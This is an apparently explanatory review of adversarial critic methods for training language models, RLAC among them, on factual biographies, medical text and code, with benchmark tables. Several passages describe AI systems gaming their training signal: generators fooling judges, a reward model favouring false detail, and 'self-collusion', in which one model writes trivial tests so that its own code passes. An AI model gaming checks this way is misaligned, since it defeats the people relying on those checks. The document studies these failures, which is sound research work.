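| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6 billion | 86.1 | 94.9 (4 billion) | 93.8 |
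| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 1.7 billion | 71.8 | 87.8 (32 billion) | 85.8 |
| Working out molecular formulas | 8 billion | 77.3 | 81.6 (32 billion) | 67.9 |

The larger judge was better on every task. It also beat the exact check, partly because Bou and colleagues trained with judges for longer. For the molecular formulas, they suggest that the judge also helped because it can rate some wrong answers above others, while an exact check gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

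RLAC may not need to be as large as these systems, because the validator decides whether a claim is true and a shortcut earns no reward unless it leads to a confirmed failure. TraceForge has no such check. A separate language model rated the authenticity of its generated reasoning at 0.54 before joint training and 0.68 afterwards, slightly above the 0.66 it gave genuine reasoning. The rating rose to 0.82 when the critic picked the best of four candidates. Generated reasoning cannot be more authentic than genuine reasoning, so part of the rise must come from features that raise the rating without making the text more authentic.

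Even with a validator, the critic has to detect a possible error before it can propose one. A small model that has never learned where Wadud led the prayer is unlikely to flag a claim that she led it at a mosque. For biographies, Wu and colleagues used a critic the same size as the generator, so their experiments do not show whether a larger critic would find more errors or a smaller one would be enough.

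### Keeping old errors in the training data

Bou and colleagues used a **replay buffer** to counter the cycling described earlier, in which old errors return once the critic has forgotten them. The buffer stored past outputs, which they mixed into the judge's training data. They used it in their most difficult experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter generator wrote abstracts for medical grant proposals and a 235-billion-parameter judge scored them. A third of each judge batch came from replay and consisted of 512 old abstracts from the previous 500 batches, along with the real abstract for each.

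The judge's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high. Bou and colleagues take this to mean that the judge still recognised the generator's earlier strategies. Replay did not stop the cycles, but it may have made them more useful, since the generator had to find new ways to fool the judge instead of returning to old ones.

The experiment cannot show how much replay contributed, because Bou and colleagues made another change at the same time. They computed rewards with a slowly updated average of the judge's recent versions to keep the rewards from changing abruptly. They did not run the same task without either change.

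Replay would be easy to add to RLAC. A confirmed failure stays confirmed even as the generator and critic change, so a developer could store each biography with its claims and verdicts and reuse them without new lookups. But the stored verdicts would include the validator's mistakes, and the critic would train on them repeatedly.

### When the critic keeps making the same kind of claim

The fixed critic was easy to evade because its tests were repetitive, but an adaptive critic can become repetitive too. If the validator often confirms false dates, DPO trains the critic to object to dates more often, even in biographies whose main errors are elsewhere. The loss doesn't reward finding different errors. If the critic makes four claims about the same wrong date, all four count as confirmed, although the last three add no information and yield no pair.

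It makes sense for the critic to concentrate on dates while most of the generator's errors are wrong dates. This becomes a problem once the generator has corrected them. DPO can only reinforce claims that the critic makes, so a critic that rarely flags anything else gets few examples of other errors to learn from.

VisPlay discourages this kind of repetition. It groups similarly worded questions and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If 60 of 240 questions are near copies of each other, each loses 0.25. RLAC uses preference pairs instead of numerical rewards, but a developer could remove duplicate claims before the lookup and choose the preferred claims from the smaller groups.

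Similar wording is an imperfect guide to similar content. The method would group two claims about birth years, but might miss that "taught at Durham" and "held a chair in Leeds" both concern someone's career. Sorting a sample of claims by subject each round would show whether the critic is targeting fewer subjects and whether the generator's errors cover fewer subjects as well.

### Letting the critic stay silent

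RLAC is zero-sum, so the critic cannot earn a reward when the biography is flawless. In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026) instead let the critic stay silent and reward it when silence is the right choice.

DPA-GRPO trains models to fill in tax forms. The generator proposes a value for one line of the form, and the critic either accepts it or objects. After an objection, the generator can keep its value or replace it.

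| | Line is correct | Line is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 0 | 1 |
| Critic stays silent | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are the critic's reward, so both models can succeed on the same line when the generator gets it right and the critic does not flag it.

An objection contains a claim, an argument and evidence, such as the figures that should have been added. It describes a failure that someone could check, but the reward depends only on whether the line is wrong, so a critic that objects to a wrong line for a false reason still gets the full reward. RLAC's validator is stricter because it checks the statement or test that the critic proposes.

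On held-out tax returns, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with DPA-GRPO filled in 57% of lines correctly, compared with 53% before training and 55% with the best method that trained only a generator. A four-billion-parameter model scored 53% with DPA-GRPO, 41% before training and 52% with the best generator-only method. DPA-GRPO's scores include the critic's help at test time, which the other methods didn't have.

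The critic helped the generator only to a limited extent. For the larger model, the reported outcomes imply that the critic objected to about three in ten wrong lines and roughly a quarter of correct ones, which is only slightly better than chance. The generator usually kept its correct values when the critic objected, and replacing a value turned a wrong line into a correct one only about 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues did not compare their rewards with a zero-sum version, so the experiment does not show whether rewarding silence helped.

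RLAC could not use these rewards directly. Yu and colleagues know the correct value of every line, so they can tell when the critic is right to report no error. RLAC's validator could determine this only by checking every statement in a biography, which the method is designed to avoid.

The critic's training could instead rank silence below a confirmed failure and above an objection that fails. If both kinds of preference pair had equal weight, DPO would push the critic to object only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. At RLAC's hit rate of about 40%, the critic would then stay silent about many biographies that contain errors, and the generator would be rewarded for them. A needless objection during training uses one lookup, whereas a missed error can teach the generator to repeat it. Requiring a claim every time is therefore safer for training, though silence becomes more valuable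 when people have to read the objections.

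## Results on factual writing

In the first of two experiments, Wu and colleagues trained generators to write short biographies from memory. They took 170 people from a collection of Wikipedia biographies and used 120 for training and 50 for testing. They instructed the generators to write exactly four or eight sentences. The generators were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, openly available language models with about four and eight billion parameters.

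### The rival methods

FactTune-FS uses exhaustive checking to give each of a person's ten biographies a FactScore, then trains the generator with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring biography in each pair. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, and training uses all of them except exact ties. If one biography of Amina Wadud has 24 supported statements out of 30 and another has 21, FactTune-FS prefers the one with 24, even though it contains six errors. In RLAC, a single confirmed error fails either biography.

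In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, the model generated all the biographies before training began. Wu and colleagues instead trained FactTune-FS with several rounds of DPO, as they did with RLAC, which probably makes it a stronger baseline than the original version.

ArmoRM is a reward model that rates a text on several fixed qualities, such as truthfulness and honesty, and combines the ratings into one score. It can detect a false statement only from what it learned in training. The ArmoRM method also ran for several rounds of DPO, presumably with the higher-scoring biography as the preferred one.

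### Biographies

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with statements counted per biography.

| Length | Method | True statements | False statements | FactScore | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sentences | Before training | 12.65 | 5.53 | 0.696 | – |
| 4 sentences | FactTune-FS | 13.31 | 3.63 | 0.786 | 168,735 |
| 4 sentences | ArmoRM | 12.96 | 6.86 | 0.654 | – |
| 4 sentences | RLAC | 13.14 | 3.37 | 0.796 | 38,400 |
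| 8 sentences | Before training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| 8 sentences | FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| 8 sentences | ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| 8 sentences | RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC has the highest FactScore at both lengths. Its eight-sentence biographies contain almost two more true statements than the untrained model's, and about nine fewer false ones.

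RLAC's lead over FactTune-FS is less clear-cut. Its eight-sentence biographies contain 0.81 fewer false statements than FactTune-FS's, but also 0.77 fewer true ones. RLAC still has the higher FactScore because errors are rare, so removing one changes the ratio more than removing a true statement does. Which biographies are better depends on how much a reader minds an error compared with a missing fact.

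Training with ArmoRM put more false statements in the four-sentence biographies. On Qwen3-4B, the number of false statements per biography rose from 6.43 to 8.69 and the number of true ones from 10.07 to 14.54, so ArmoRM seems to reward detail whether or not it is true.

The outcome of training also depends on chance, such as which biographies the generator samples, so Wu and colleagues ran each method three times on Qwen3-4B with eight sentences. The table shows the mean and standard deviation.

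| Method | FactScore | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.616 ± 0.006 | 12.05 ± 0.19 | 19.03 ± 0.41 |
| ArmoRM | 0.705 ± 0.013 | 9.39 ± 0.58 | 22.51 ± 1.00 |
| FactTune-FS | 0.793 ± 0.017 | 5.66 ± 0.48 | 21.67 ± 0.79 |
| RLAC | 0.831 ± 0.016 | 4.37 ± 0.48 | 21.45 ± 0.31 |

RLAC writes more true statements than the untrained model but slightly fewer than either competing method. Wu and colleagues write, however, that it improves on the baselines in correct content as well as in FactScore. Its FactScore is higher because it makes fewer false statements. With three runs of each method, the 95% confidence interval for its 0.038 lead over FactTune-FS extends from just above 0 to about 0.075.

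The Qwen3-8B results come from single runs. If they vary as much as the Qwen3-4B results, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.023, which is about as large as RLAC's lead of 0.022. In RLAC's favor, it came out ahead in every comparison, including four-sentence biographies on Qwen3-4B (0.776 against 0.754). An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from a different family, showed the same pattern.

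Repeating the training cannot show how much the results depend on the choice of the 50 test people, because every run uses the same ones. If the generator writes one biography for each person, RLAC's score of 0.889 is based on about 1,370 statements, which would give a margin of error of about 0.017 if every statement were independent. The true margin is probably wider because errors are likely to cluster in the biographies of obscure people, although part of this error cancels when the two methods are compared, since both are tested on the same people.

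Wu and colleagues do not report how many biographies are free of errors, which is what RLAC's objective is meant to maximise. At a FactScore of 0.889, only about 4% would be flawless if errors were independent. The real share is probably higher if errors cluster, but most biographies must still contain at least one error unless errors are concentrated in very few of them.

### Medical questions

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* also covered medical questions, but its question set was never released. Wu and colleagues built their own from 170 common medical conditions on Wikipedia, again with 120 for training and 50 for testing, and trained Qwen3-4B to write eight sentences about each.

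| Method | True statements | False statements | FactScore | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 | 3.38 | 0.909 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 34.2 | 1.99 | 0.945 | 524,329 |
| ArmoRM | 35.1 | 2.36 | 0.937 | – |
| RLAC | 35.2 | 1.67 | 0.955 | 76,800 |

The model trained with RLAC wrote the most true statements here and the fewest false ones. The differences are small because the untrained model was already right 91% of the time. With one answer per condition, the RLAC model made about 16 fewer false statements than the FactTune-FS model in the whole test, and this result comes from a single run.

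ArmoRM comes much closer to the other methods than it did on biographies. Common diseases appear in far more training text than most people's lives do, so a reward model may be better at spotting errors about them without looking anything up. The experiment trains a new generator on medical text, so it shows that the method works on another subject. It does not show that training a generator on biographies makes it more accurate about medicine.

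### Accuracy and distance from the starting model

Wu and colleagues also plotted FactScore against KL divergence from the untrained model. On Qwen3-8B with eight sentences, RLAC's FactScore dips briefly, then climbs to 0.889 as KL divergence grows. FactTune-FS's score also rises with KL divergence and ends at 0.867. With ArmoRM, KL divergence grows without a matching gain in accuracy, and FactScore ends at 0.723. The contrast between RLAC and ArmoRM is similar on the Llama model.

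They interpret ArmoRM's curve as reward hacking, but it shows only that ArmoRM and FactScore give high scores to different biographies. ArmoRM rates general quality, of which accuracy is one part, while the other two methods train on the same lookup that the test uses. Showing reward hacking would also require evidence that ArmoRM's own score kept rising while readers saw no improvement in the biographies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's warning against comparing training methods by KL divergence applies here too, so each curve is better evidence about its own method than about the gap between methods.

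### Where the saving in checks comes from

For eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B, FactTune-FS used 5.7 times as many checks as RLAC in total and about 7.5 times as many per round. The total ratio is smaller because RLAC ran for 16 rounds and FactTune-FS for only about 12, judging by its number of checks. For four-sentence biographies, FactTune-FS made about 20,400 checks per round, while RLAC made 4,800, the same as for eight sentences. Both methods ran for about eight rounds at this length, and FactTune-FS used 4.4 times as many checks in total.

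It is fairer to compare how many checks each method needs to reach the same accuracy. RLAC needed about 67,000 checks to reach a FactScore of 0.84, and FactTune-FS needed 368,000. RLAC took 14 rounds to reach that score and FactTune-FS took roughly ten, so RLAC improved less per round but used far fewer checks in each.

Lookups account for only part of the resources used in training. Each additional round of RLAC also requires writing new biographies and failure claims and updating two models instead of one. FactTune-FS has an extra step of its own, in which a language model splits every biography into statements. Wu and colleagues do not compare total computing time, so RLAC's advantage is clearest when lookups account for most of the resources used.

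The number of rounds also affects the accuracy results. In the three runs on Qwen3-4B, RLAC used 70,667 ± 20,072 checks, so some runs must have lasted much longer than others. Wu and colleagues give no rule for when to stop. If they chose the stopping point using test scores, the reported FactScores would be somewhat too high for every method.

### Does a higher FactScore mean fewer errors?

RLAC and FactTune-FS both get their training signal from FactScore's lookup, and both are evaluated with FactScore. A generator that learned to exploit gaps in Wikipedia or mistakes in the lookup would therefore also score well in the evaluation.

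*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* reports a partial check of this, in which people recruited online compared texts by a seven-billion-parameter model with the relevant Wikipedia article and counted the errors.

| Task | Judged by | Before FactTune-FS | After FactTune-FS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 0.582 | 0.846 | 0.264 |
| Biographies | FactScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | 0.252 |
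| Medical questions | People | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.176 |
| Medical questions | FactScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | 0.272 |

For biographies, FactScore's scores were too high both before and after training, but it measured the improvement well. For medical questions, it overstated the improvement by about half. The human raters also relied on Wikipedia, so they could not have noticed gaps in Wikipedia itself. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings for RLAC, whose critic is rewarded for finding statements that the lookup wrongly rejects.

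The source used to check facts can affect the results more than the choice of training method. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods for making long or short answers more accurate, though not RLAC or FactTune-FS. When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed. For comparison, RLAC leads FactTune-FS by 2.2 points on Qwen3-8B.

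Amatya and colleagues also used all five methods to train the same eight-billion-parameter model, and ran the same tests on each version. None significantly improved on the untrained model, apart from one small gain and a misleading one caused by one-word answers. The methods may work better than this suggests, because the training budgets were smaller than in the original papers and each method was run only once. Still, the result is a reason to wait for an independent reproduction before relying on RLAC's exact scores.

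RLAC's 0.889 cannot be compared directly with scores from other papers, because the same model can score very differently in different studies. Wu and colleagues report that, before training, about 35% of the statements in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were false. Chen, Asai and colleagues report 76.2% for Qwen3-8B, but they had it write about different people and extracted and checked the statements in another way.

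### How other methods discourage short answers

RLAC's biographies have a fixed number of sentences, which limits how much the generator can leave out. Most recent work on reinforcement learning for factual writing uses open-ended questions whose answers have no set length, so it needs other safeguards against omission. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses two of these methods as representative baselines, one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and one by Chen, Asai and colleagues.

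Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the comparison with the original model's answer, described earlier, as their safeguard. They also tried DPO, using only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so without this limit DPO learns to write much less.

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model (%) |
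|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| DPO with pairs of similar length | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| GRPO with comparison to the original answer | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DPO matched GRPO's precision and did not reduce the number of supported claims, but the judging model usually preferred the original answers. Controlling length was not enough to keep the answers useful. RLAC could have the same problem, because Wu and colleagues control the number of sentences in its biographies but do not test whether readers prefer the biographies.

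The comparison with the original answer is not a complete safeguard either. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this method for a tenth of the original steps, 36% of its biographies contained true statements that did not address the request.

Chen, Asai and colleagues combine their all-or-nothing reward with a KL penalty, and they stop training if the score on any of ten tests of general ability falls by more than 10%. On biographies, their method reduced the share of false statements from 76.2% to 45.8%, while a reward based on precision reduced it to 51.7%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, fell only from 54.7 to 53.9 with their method, but fell to 42.2 with the precision reward.

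The reward still favours declining to answer when the model is unsure, because "I don't know" contains no error and earns full marks. When the instructions allowed this answer, the trained Qwen3-8B gave it to 55% of one set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Declining may be right for a single question, but a biography would be of little use if the model left out half of the person's life.

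A checklist deals with omissions more directly. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models list the points a good answer to each question should cover and a third merge the lists. They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO using several rewards.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence (%) | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
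| None (original model) | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and comparison with the original answer | 27.3 | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone led to answers with less information, while rewarding coverage alone led to answers with far more information and many more errors. The combined reward improved on the original model in both accuracy and coverage, but lost most of the accuracy gained by rewarding support alone. For biographies written from memory, the share of fully supported answers stayed near zero under every reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model having too little information about the people.

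A checklist written by a stronger model may require facts the generator never learned. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the checklist from the model's own knowledge. Before training, the model answers each question eight times, a separate model checks the claims against Wikipedia, and the supported claims form the checklist after duplicates and minor points are removed. During training, the reward depends partly on how many of these facts the model includes, and a small reward model estimates whether other claims are true, so no further lookups are needed.

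In their experiments, rewards based only on FactScore consistently improved precision but reduced coverage, while the checklist method gave the best balance of the two. RLAC could use the same kind of list so its critic could object to omissions. For example, the critic might claim that a biography of Wadud leaves out where she taught, and the validator would confirm the claim only if the untrained generator had once stated that fact correctly.

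## Results on code

A complete check of an eight-sentence biography takes about 30 lookups, but a function can have far too many possible inputs to test them all. One that accepts a list of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99 has $100^{10}$ possible inputs, and running a million of them per second would take about three million years. A single test takes almost no compute, so Wu and colleagues report the number of tests only for completeness and judge RLAC on code by how many problems the trained generator solves.

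The critic helps by choosing which inputs to try. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, ten random tests have about a 1% chance of exposing it. A critic that reads the program first, as in the canvas example, may expose it with a single test.

### RLAC against supplied tests and a reward model

Wu and colleagues trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model with about seven billion parameters. The instruct version had already been trained to follow instructions. They drew 2,000 problems at random from the roughly 22,000 in the harder part of AceCode-87K.

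The paper compares RLAC with two methods that use the full 22,000 problems. AceCoder-Rule runs the tests supplied with each problem and gives the program a reward of 1 or 0, which is the closest equivalent to exhaustive checking for code. AceCoder-RM uses a reward model trained on about 300,000 preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of problems the instruct version solved on the first attempt, with the base version's average in the last row.

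| Benchmark | Before training | AceCoder-RM | AceCoder-Rule | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.5 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| HumanEval Plus | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| MBPP | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| MBPP Plus | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| BigCodeBench Complete | 49.5 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| BigCodeBench Complete, hard part | 19.6 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| BigCodeBench Instruct | 41.8 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
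| BigCodeBench Instruct, hard part | 20.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.2 | 35.0 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| **Average** | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| **Average, base version** | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |

HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python exercises, and their Plus versions run more tests on each solution. BigCodeBench requires programs that call many library functions, and LiveCodeBench contains contest problems.

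RLAC has the highest average for both versions, but it leads AceCoder-Rule by only 0.7 points on the instruct version and 0.9 on the base version. On the instruct version, AceCoder-RM beats RLAC on MBPP, and AceCoder-Rule beats it on BigCodeBench Instruct. All three methods slightly lower the instruct version's score on the hard part of BigCodeBench Instruct. On the base version, AceCoder-Rule leads on both parts of BigCodeBench Instruct, and RLAC leaves the LiveCodeBench score unchanged. Wu and colleagues' claim that RLAC improves performance on all benchmarks is therefore slightly too strong.

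The instruct version's lead also depends heavily on one set of 164 problems, which supplies two of the nine scores in the average, HumanEval and HumanEval Plus. RLAC solved four more of these problems than AceCoder-Rule under the original tests and two more under the stricter ones, which accounts for more than half of its lead. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs for code, but their run with GPT-4o's reference solutions also averaged higher than AceCoder-Rule, so luck is less likely to explain the whole difference.

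AceCoder-RM lowered the base version's average by 1.7 points. It also led the instruct version to solve four fewer HumanEval problems, although it raised the MBPP score by 3.2 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to reward hacking. They argue that the reward model was trained on noisy tests and could not adapt as the generator's programs became less like those in its training data. The scores fit this explanation, but they would be much the same if the reward model had judged programs poorly from the start.

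### Where the saving in tests comes from

AceCoder-Rule ran about 7.86 million tests during training and RLAC ran 192,000, about 97.5% fewer. Most of the reduction comes from training on 2,000 problems instead of 22,000, a factor of 11. RLAC also ran fewer tests per problem, 96 compared with about 357, a factor of 3.7.

RLAC's figure equals exactly six rounds of 32,000 proposed tests, so it counts each test once, although the validator runs each one on both the reference solution and the generator's function. The figure also seems to leave out the tests that Wu and colleagues ran earlier to select the reference solutions.

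The comparison does not show that the critic enables RLAC to learn more from a tenth of the problems, though such a gain would be valuable whatever its cause. RLAC also had a reference solution that gives an expected output for any input, while AceCoder-Rule had only the supplied tests. A better comparison, which Wu and colleagues do not report, would train the same generator with DPO on the same 2,000 problems, using the supplied tests instead of the critic's.

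### Tests that include an answer

RLAC's critic supplies only an input, while a complete **unit test** also includes the expected output. A complete test is harder to write, but a developer can use it on a new problem that has no reference solution.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the next palindrome (a number that reads the same in both directions) after a given number. The faulty version works only for multiples of 10, so a test with the input 120 and the expected output 121 is correct but misses the bug. A test with the input 123 and the expected output 131 exposes it.

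Suppose the test writer picks 123 as an input but wrongly works out the expected output as 132. Every correct function returns 131 and fails, while a faulty function that returns 132 passes. If these test results determine the preference pairs, training pushes the code writer towards the faulty function.

Four systems from 2025 train a model to write complete tests. UTGen (Prasad and colleagues, 2025) and ATGEN (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) train only the test writer. The other two also train the code writer. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, and *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL.

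| System | What learns | Training method | Predicts the expected output | Reference needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAC | Critic and code writer | DPO | No | Reference program |
| UTGen | Test writer | Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Correct program |
| ATGen | Test writer | GRPO | Yes | Correct program and human-written tests |
| CURE | One model in both roles | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Supplied tests |
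| UTRL | Test writer and code writer, in turn | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Reference program |

### Output accuracy and attack rate

Li, Dai and colleagues measure a test writer in two ways. **Output accuracy** is the share of its tests whose expected output matches that of a correct program. **Attack rate** is the share of its tests that have a correct expected output and also make a given faulty program fail. Prasad and colleagues use "attack rate" for the share of inputs on which the faulty and correct programs disagree, regardless of the output the test writer predicted. The table lists these two attack rates separately. The studies used different faulty programs, so scores are comparable only within a study.

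| Study | Test writer | Input exposes the bug (%) | Expected output is correct (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Untrained, asked for any valid test | 26.3 | 57.3 | 13.5 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Untrained, asked to break the program | 39.8 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| Prasad and colleagues | UTGen | 42.0 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Li, Dai and colleagues | Separate rewards for the input and the output | 62.6 | 44.7 | 30.1 |
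| Li, Dai and colleagues | Reward only when both succeed | 47.5 | 67.7 | 29.7 |

The inputs most likely to expose a bug tend to be unusual, and their correct outputs are harder to work out. When Prasad and colleagues asked an untrained seven-billion-parameter model for a test that would break the program, rather than any valid test, it found more revealing inputs but got more of the expected outputs wrong, and the share of usable tests hardly changed. Li, Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed the reward, with the two measures moving by 15 and 23 points while the share of usable tests stayed near 30%.

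UTGen improves both measures by learning from correct examples. Prasad and colleagues take a problem with a correct program and have a language model introduce bugs into the program. The model then proposes inputs, and the researchers keep the inputs on which the faulty and correct versions give different outputs. The correct program supplies the expected output, and the model writes an explanation of how to reach it. The test writer learns to reproduce the explanation and the test. A test writer with 32 billion parameters wrote usable tests for 34.7% of the faulty programs, compared with 33.3% for GPT-4o.

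Prasad and colleagues also measured how much wrong expected outputs affect program repair with UTGen's tests. Their system normally predicts each output eight times and discards the test unless more than half the predictions agree. The seven-billion-parameter model repaired 37.5% of programs with this vote and only 26.2% without it. For tests that were not aimed at the bug, removing the vote lowered the repair rate by only four percentage points, probably because their outputs were easier to predict. This experiment repairs programs without training the model, but a code writer trained on the same tests would receive the same wrong verdicts.

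### A harder opponent that does not learn

UTGen's training bugs are chosen in advance, whereas ATGen introduces harder ones as its test writer improves. Once the test writer can expose the bug in a program, ATGen samples new solutions to the same problem from GPT-4o-mini. It looks for one that passes the test writer's latest test but fails at least one human-written test, and uses that program as the next target.

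GPT-4o-mini, the generator, stays fixed and has no training loss. The test writer faces harder programs because the system changes which of GPT-4o-mini's programs it selects. Li, Dai and colleagues could have asked GPT-4o-mini to plant subtle bugs, which would have been cheaper, but they were concerned that the test writer would then learn to find artificial mistakes.

They tested ATGen on 911 faulty programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini.

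| Test writer | Output accuracy (%) | Attack rate (%) | Attack rate on the hardest third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.6 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| UTGen, 7 billion parameters | 31.8 | 16.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2 | 23.4 | 20.1 |
| ATGen with fixed programs | 71.6 | 34.0 | 18.4 |
| ATGen with harder programs | 74.4 | 37.0 | 21.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of faulty programs, which raises the attack rate by almost 20 points. Selecting harder programs adds three more points. On the hardest third of the bugs, ATGen beats GPT-4-turbo by one point, or about three programs.

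Harder targets were also difficult to find. With up to ten attempts per problem, 17.1% of the programs met both conditions. Allowing up to 30 attempts raised the share only to 23.7%. The extra attempts lowered output accuracy from 74.1% to 70.7%, while the share of inputs that exposed a bug rose by two points.

The generated tests can help select programs. Li, Dai and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the one that passed the most generated tests. With ten tests from ATGen, the chosen solution was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for UTGen and 38.3% for human-written tests, which served as an upper limit. Generating more than ten tests did not help further. Li, Dai and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which trains the model to find one revealing test but does not encourage it to make a second test different from the first. RLAC's critic can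 repeat itself for the same reason.

A three-billion-parameter code writer trained on the test writer's tests solved more problems than one trained on UTGen's tests. The test writer's training had finished before the code writer's began, so the two models did not adapt to each other.

### Training both sides

CURE does not need to be given correct programs, but Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that its main version still relies on correct tests supplied with each problem. These tests sort the sampled programs into correct and incorrect ones. CURE can then reward a generated test for passing the correct programs and failing the others.

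Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *ACE*, compared CURE's seven-billion-parameter model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CURE's model solved 29.5% of MBPP problems, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 24.1%. Their respective scores were 33.5% and 30.4% on LiveCodeBench, and 26.4% and 23.2% on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems.

UTRL is closer to RLAC because it trains two models with opposing goals. The test writer earns what Lee and colleagues call a discrimination reward for exposing faults in the code writer's solutions, and the code writer learns to pass the tests. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better tests than both GPT-4.1 and a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. This comparison is about the quality of the tests, so it gives little evidence of how much the code writer improved.

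### Keeping the tests difficult

A model that writes both the programs and the tests can make its own work easy by writing trivial tests. It loses reward as the test writer but gains it back as the code writer. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion. Systems with one model can prevent it by showing the test writer only the problem, not the program, but then the tests cannot target a particular bug.

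Code-A1 uses two separate models, both trained with GRPO, and lets the test writer read the program. This is the same arrangement as in RLAC, except that the test writer also predicts expected outputs. The system checks each prediction against a reference solution and replaces any wrong one with the correct output before running the test, so the mistake lowers the test writer's reward without penalizing correct code.

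The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" for each problem, a list of earlier tests that the code writer failed. A test leaves the list once the code writer passes it. This is a form of replay buffer, and it lets the system judge whether new tests are harder than old ones. The test writer's reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}V + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}$$

where $V$ is the share of its tests that are valid, with the right expected output, and $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of stored and new tests that the program passes.

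Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests. The test writer produces five new tests, four with correct expected outputs, and the program passes two of the five. The reward is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.70$. Five trivial tests, all valid and all passed, would receive $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so even this small difference favors the harder set. If only three of the harder set's expected outputs had been correct, its reward would have been 0.60, lower than that of the trivial set.

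The balance between validity and difficulty in the test writer's reward matters. When Wang, Yan and colleagues rewarded only validity, the test writer settled on trivial tests. Rewarding only difficulty made training unstable, and the test writer found hard tests mostly by chance.

They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 9,688 problems. The scores are averages over HumanEval Plus, MBPP Plus and BigCodeBench.

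| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Supplied tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model in both roles | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 has the highest average at every size, but it beats training on the supplied tests by only 0.35 to 1.01 points. RLAC leads AceCoder-Rule by about as much. In both cases, an adaptive opponent seems to help a little more than a good fixed set of tests, and training without one achieves most of the gain over the untrained model. Wang, Yan and colleagues describe the supplied tests as human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, which its creators call a synthetic dataset. The result therefore does not show that the test writer outperforms human testers.

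In experiments on the smallest model, hiding the program from the test writer lowered the average from 56.95 to 55.00, and removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.78. Both scores are below the 56.23 achieved with the supplied tests. Asking the test writer only for inputs, as RLAC does, lowered the average to 56.59. The test writer became much worse at writing complete tests, but that matters little to a developer who wants only the trained code writer.

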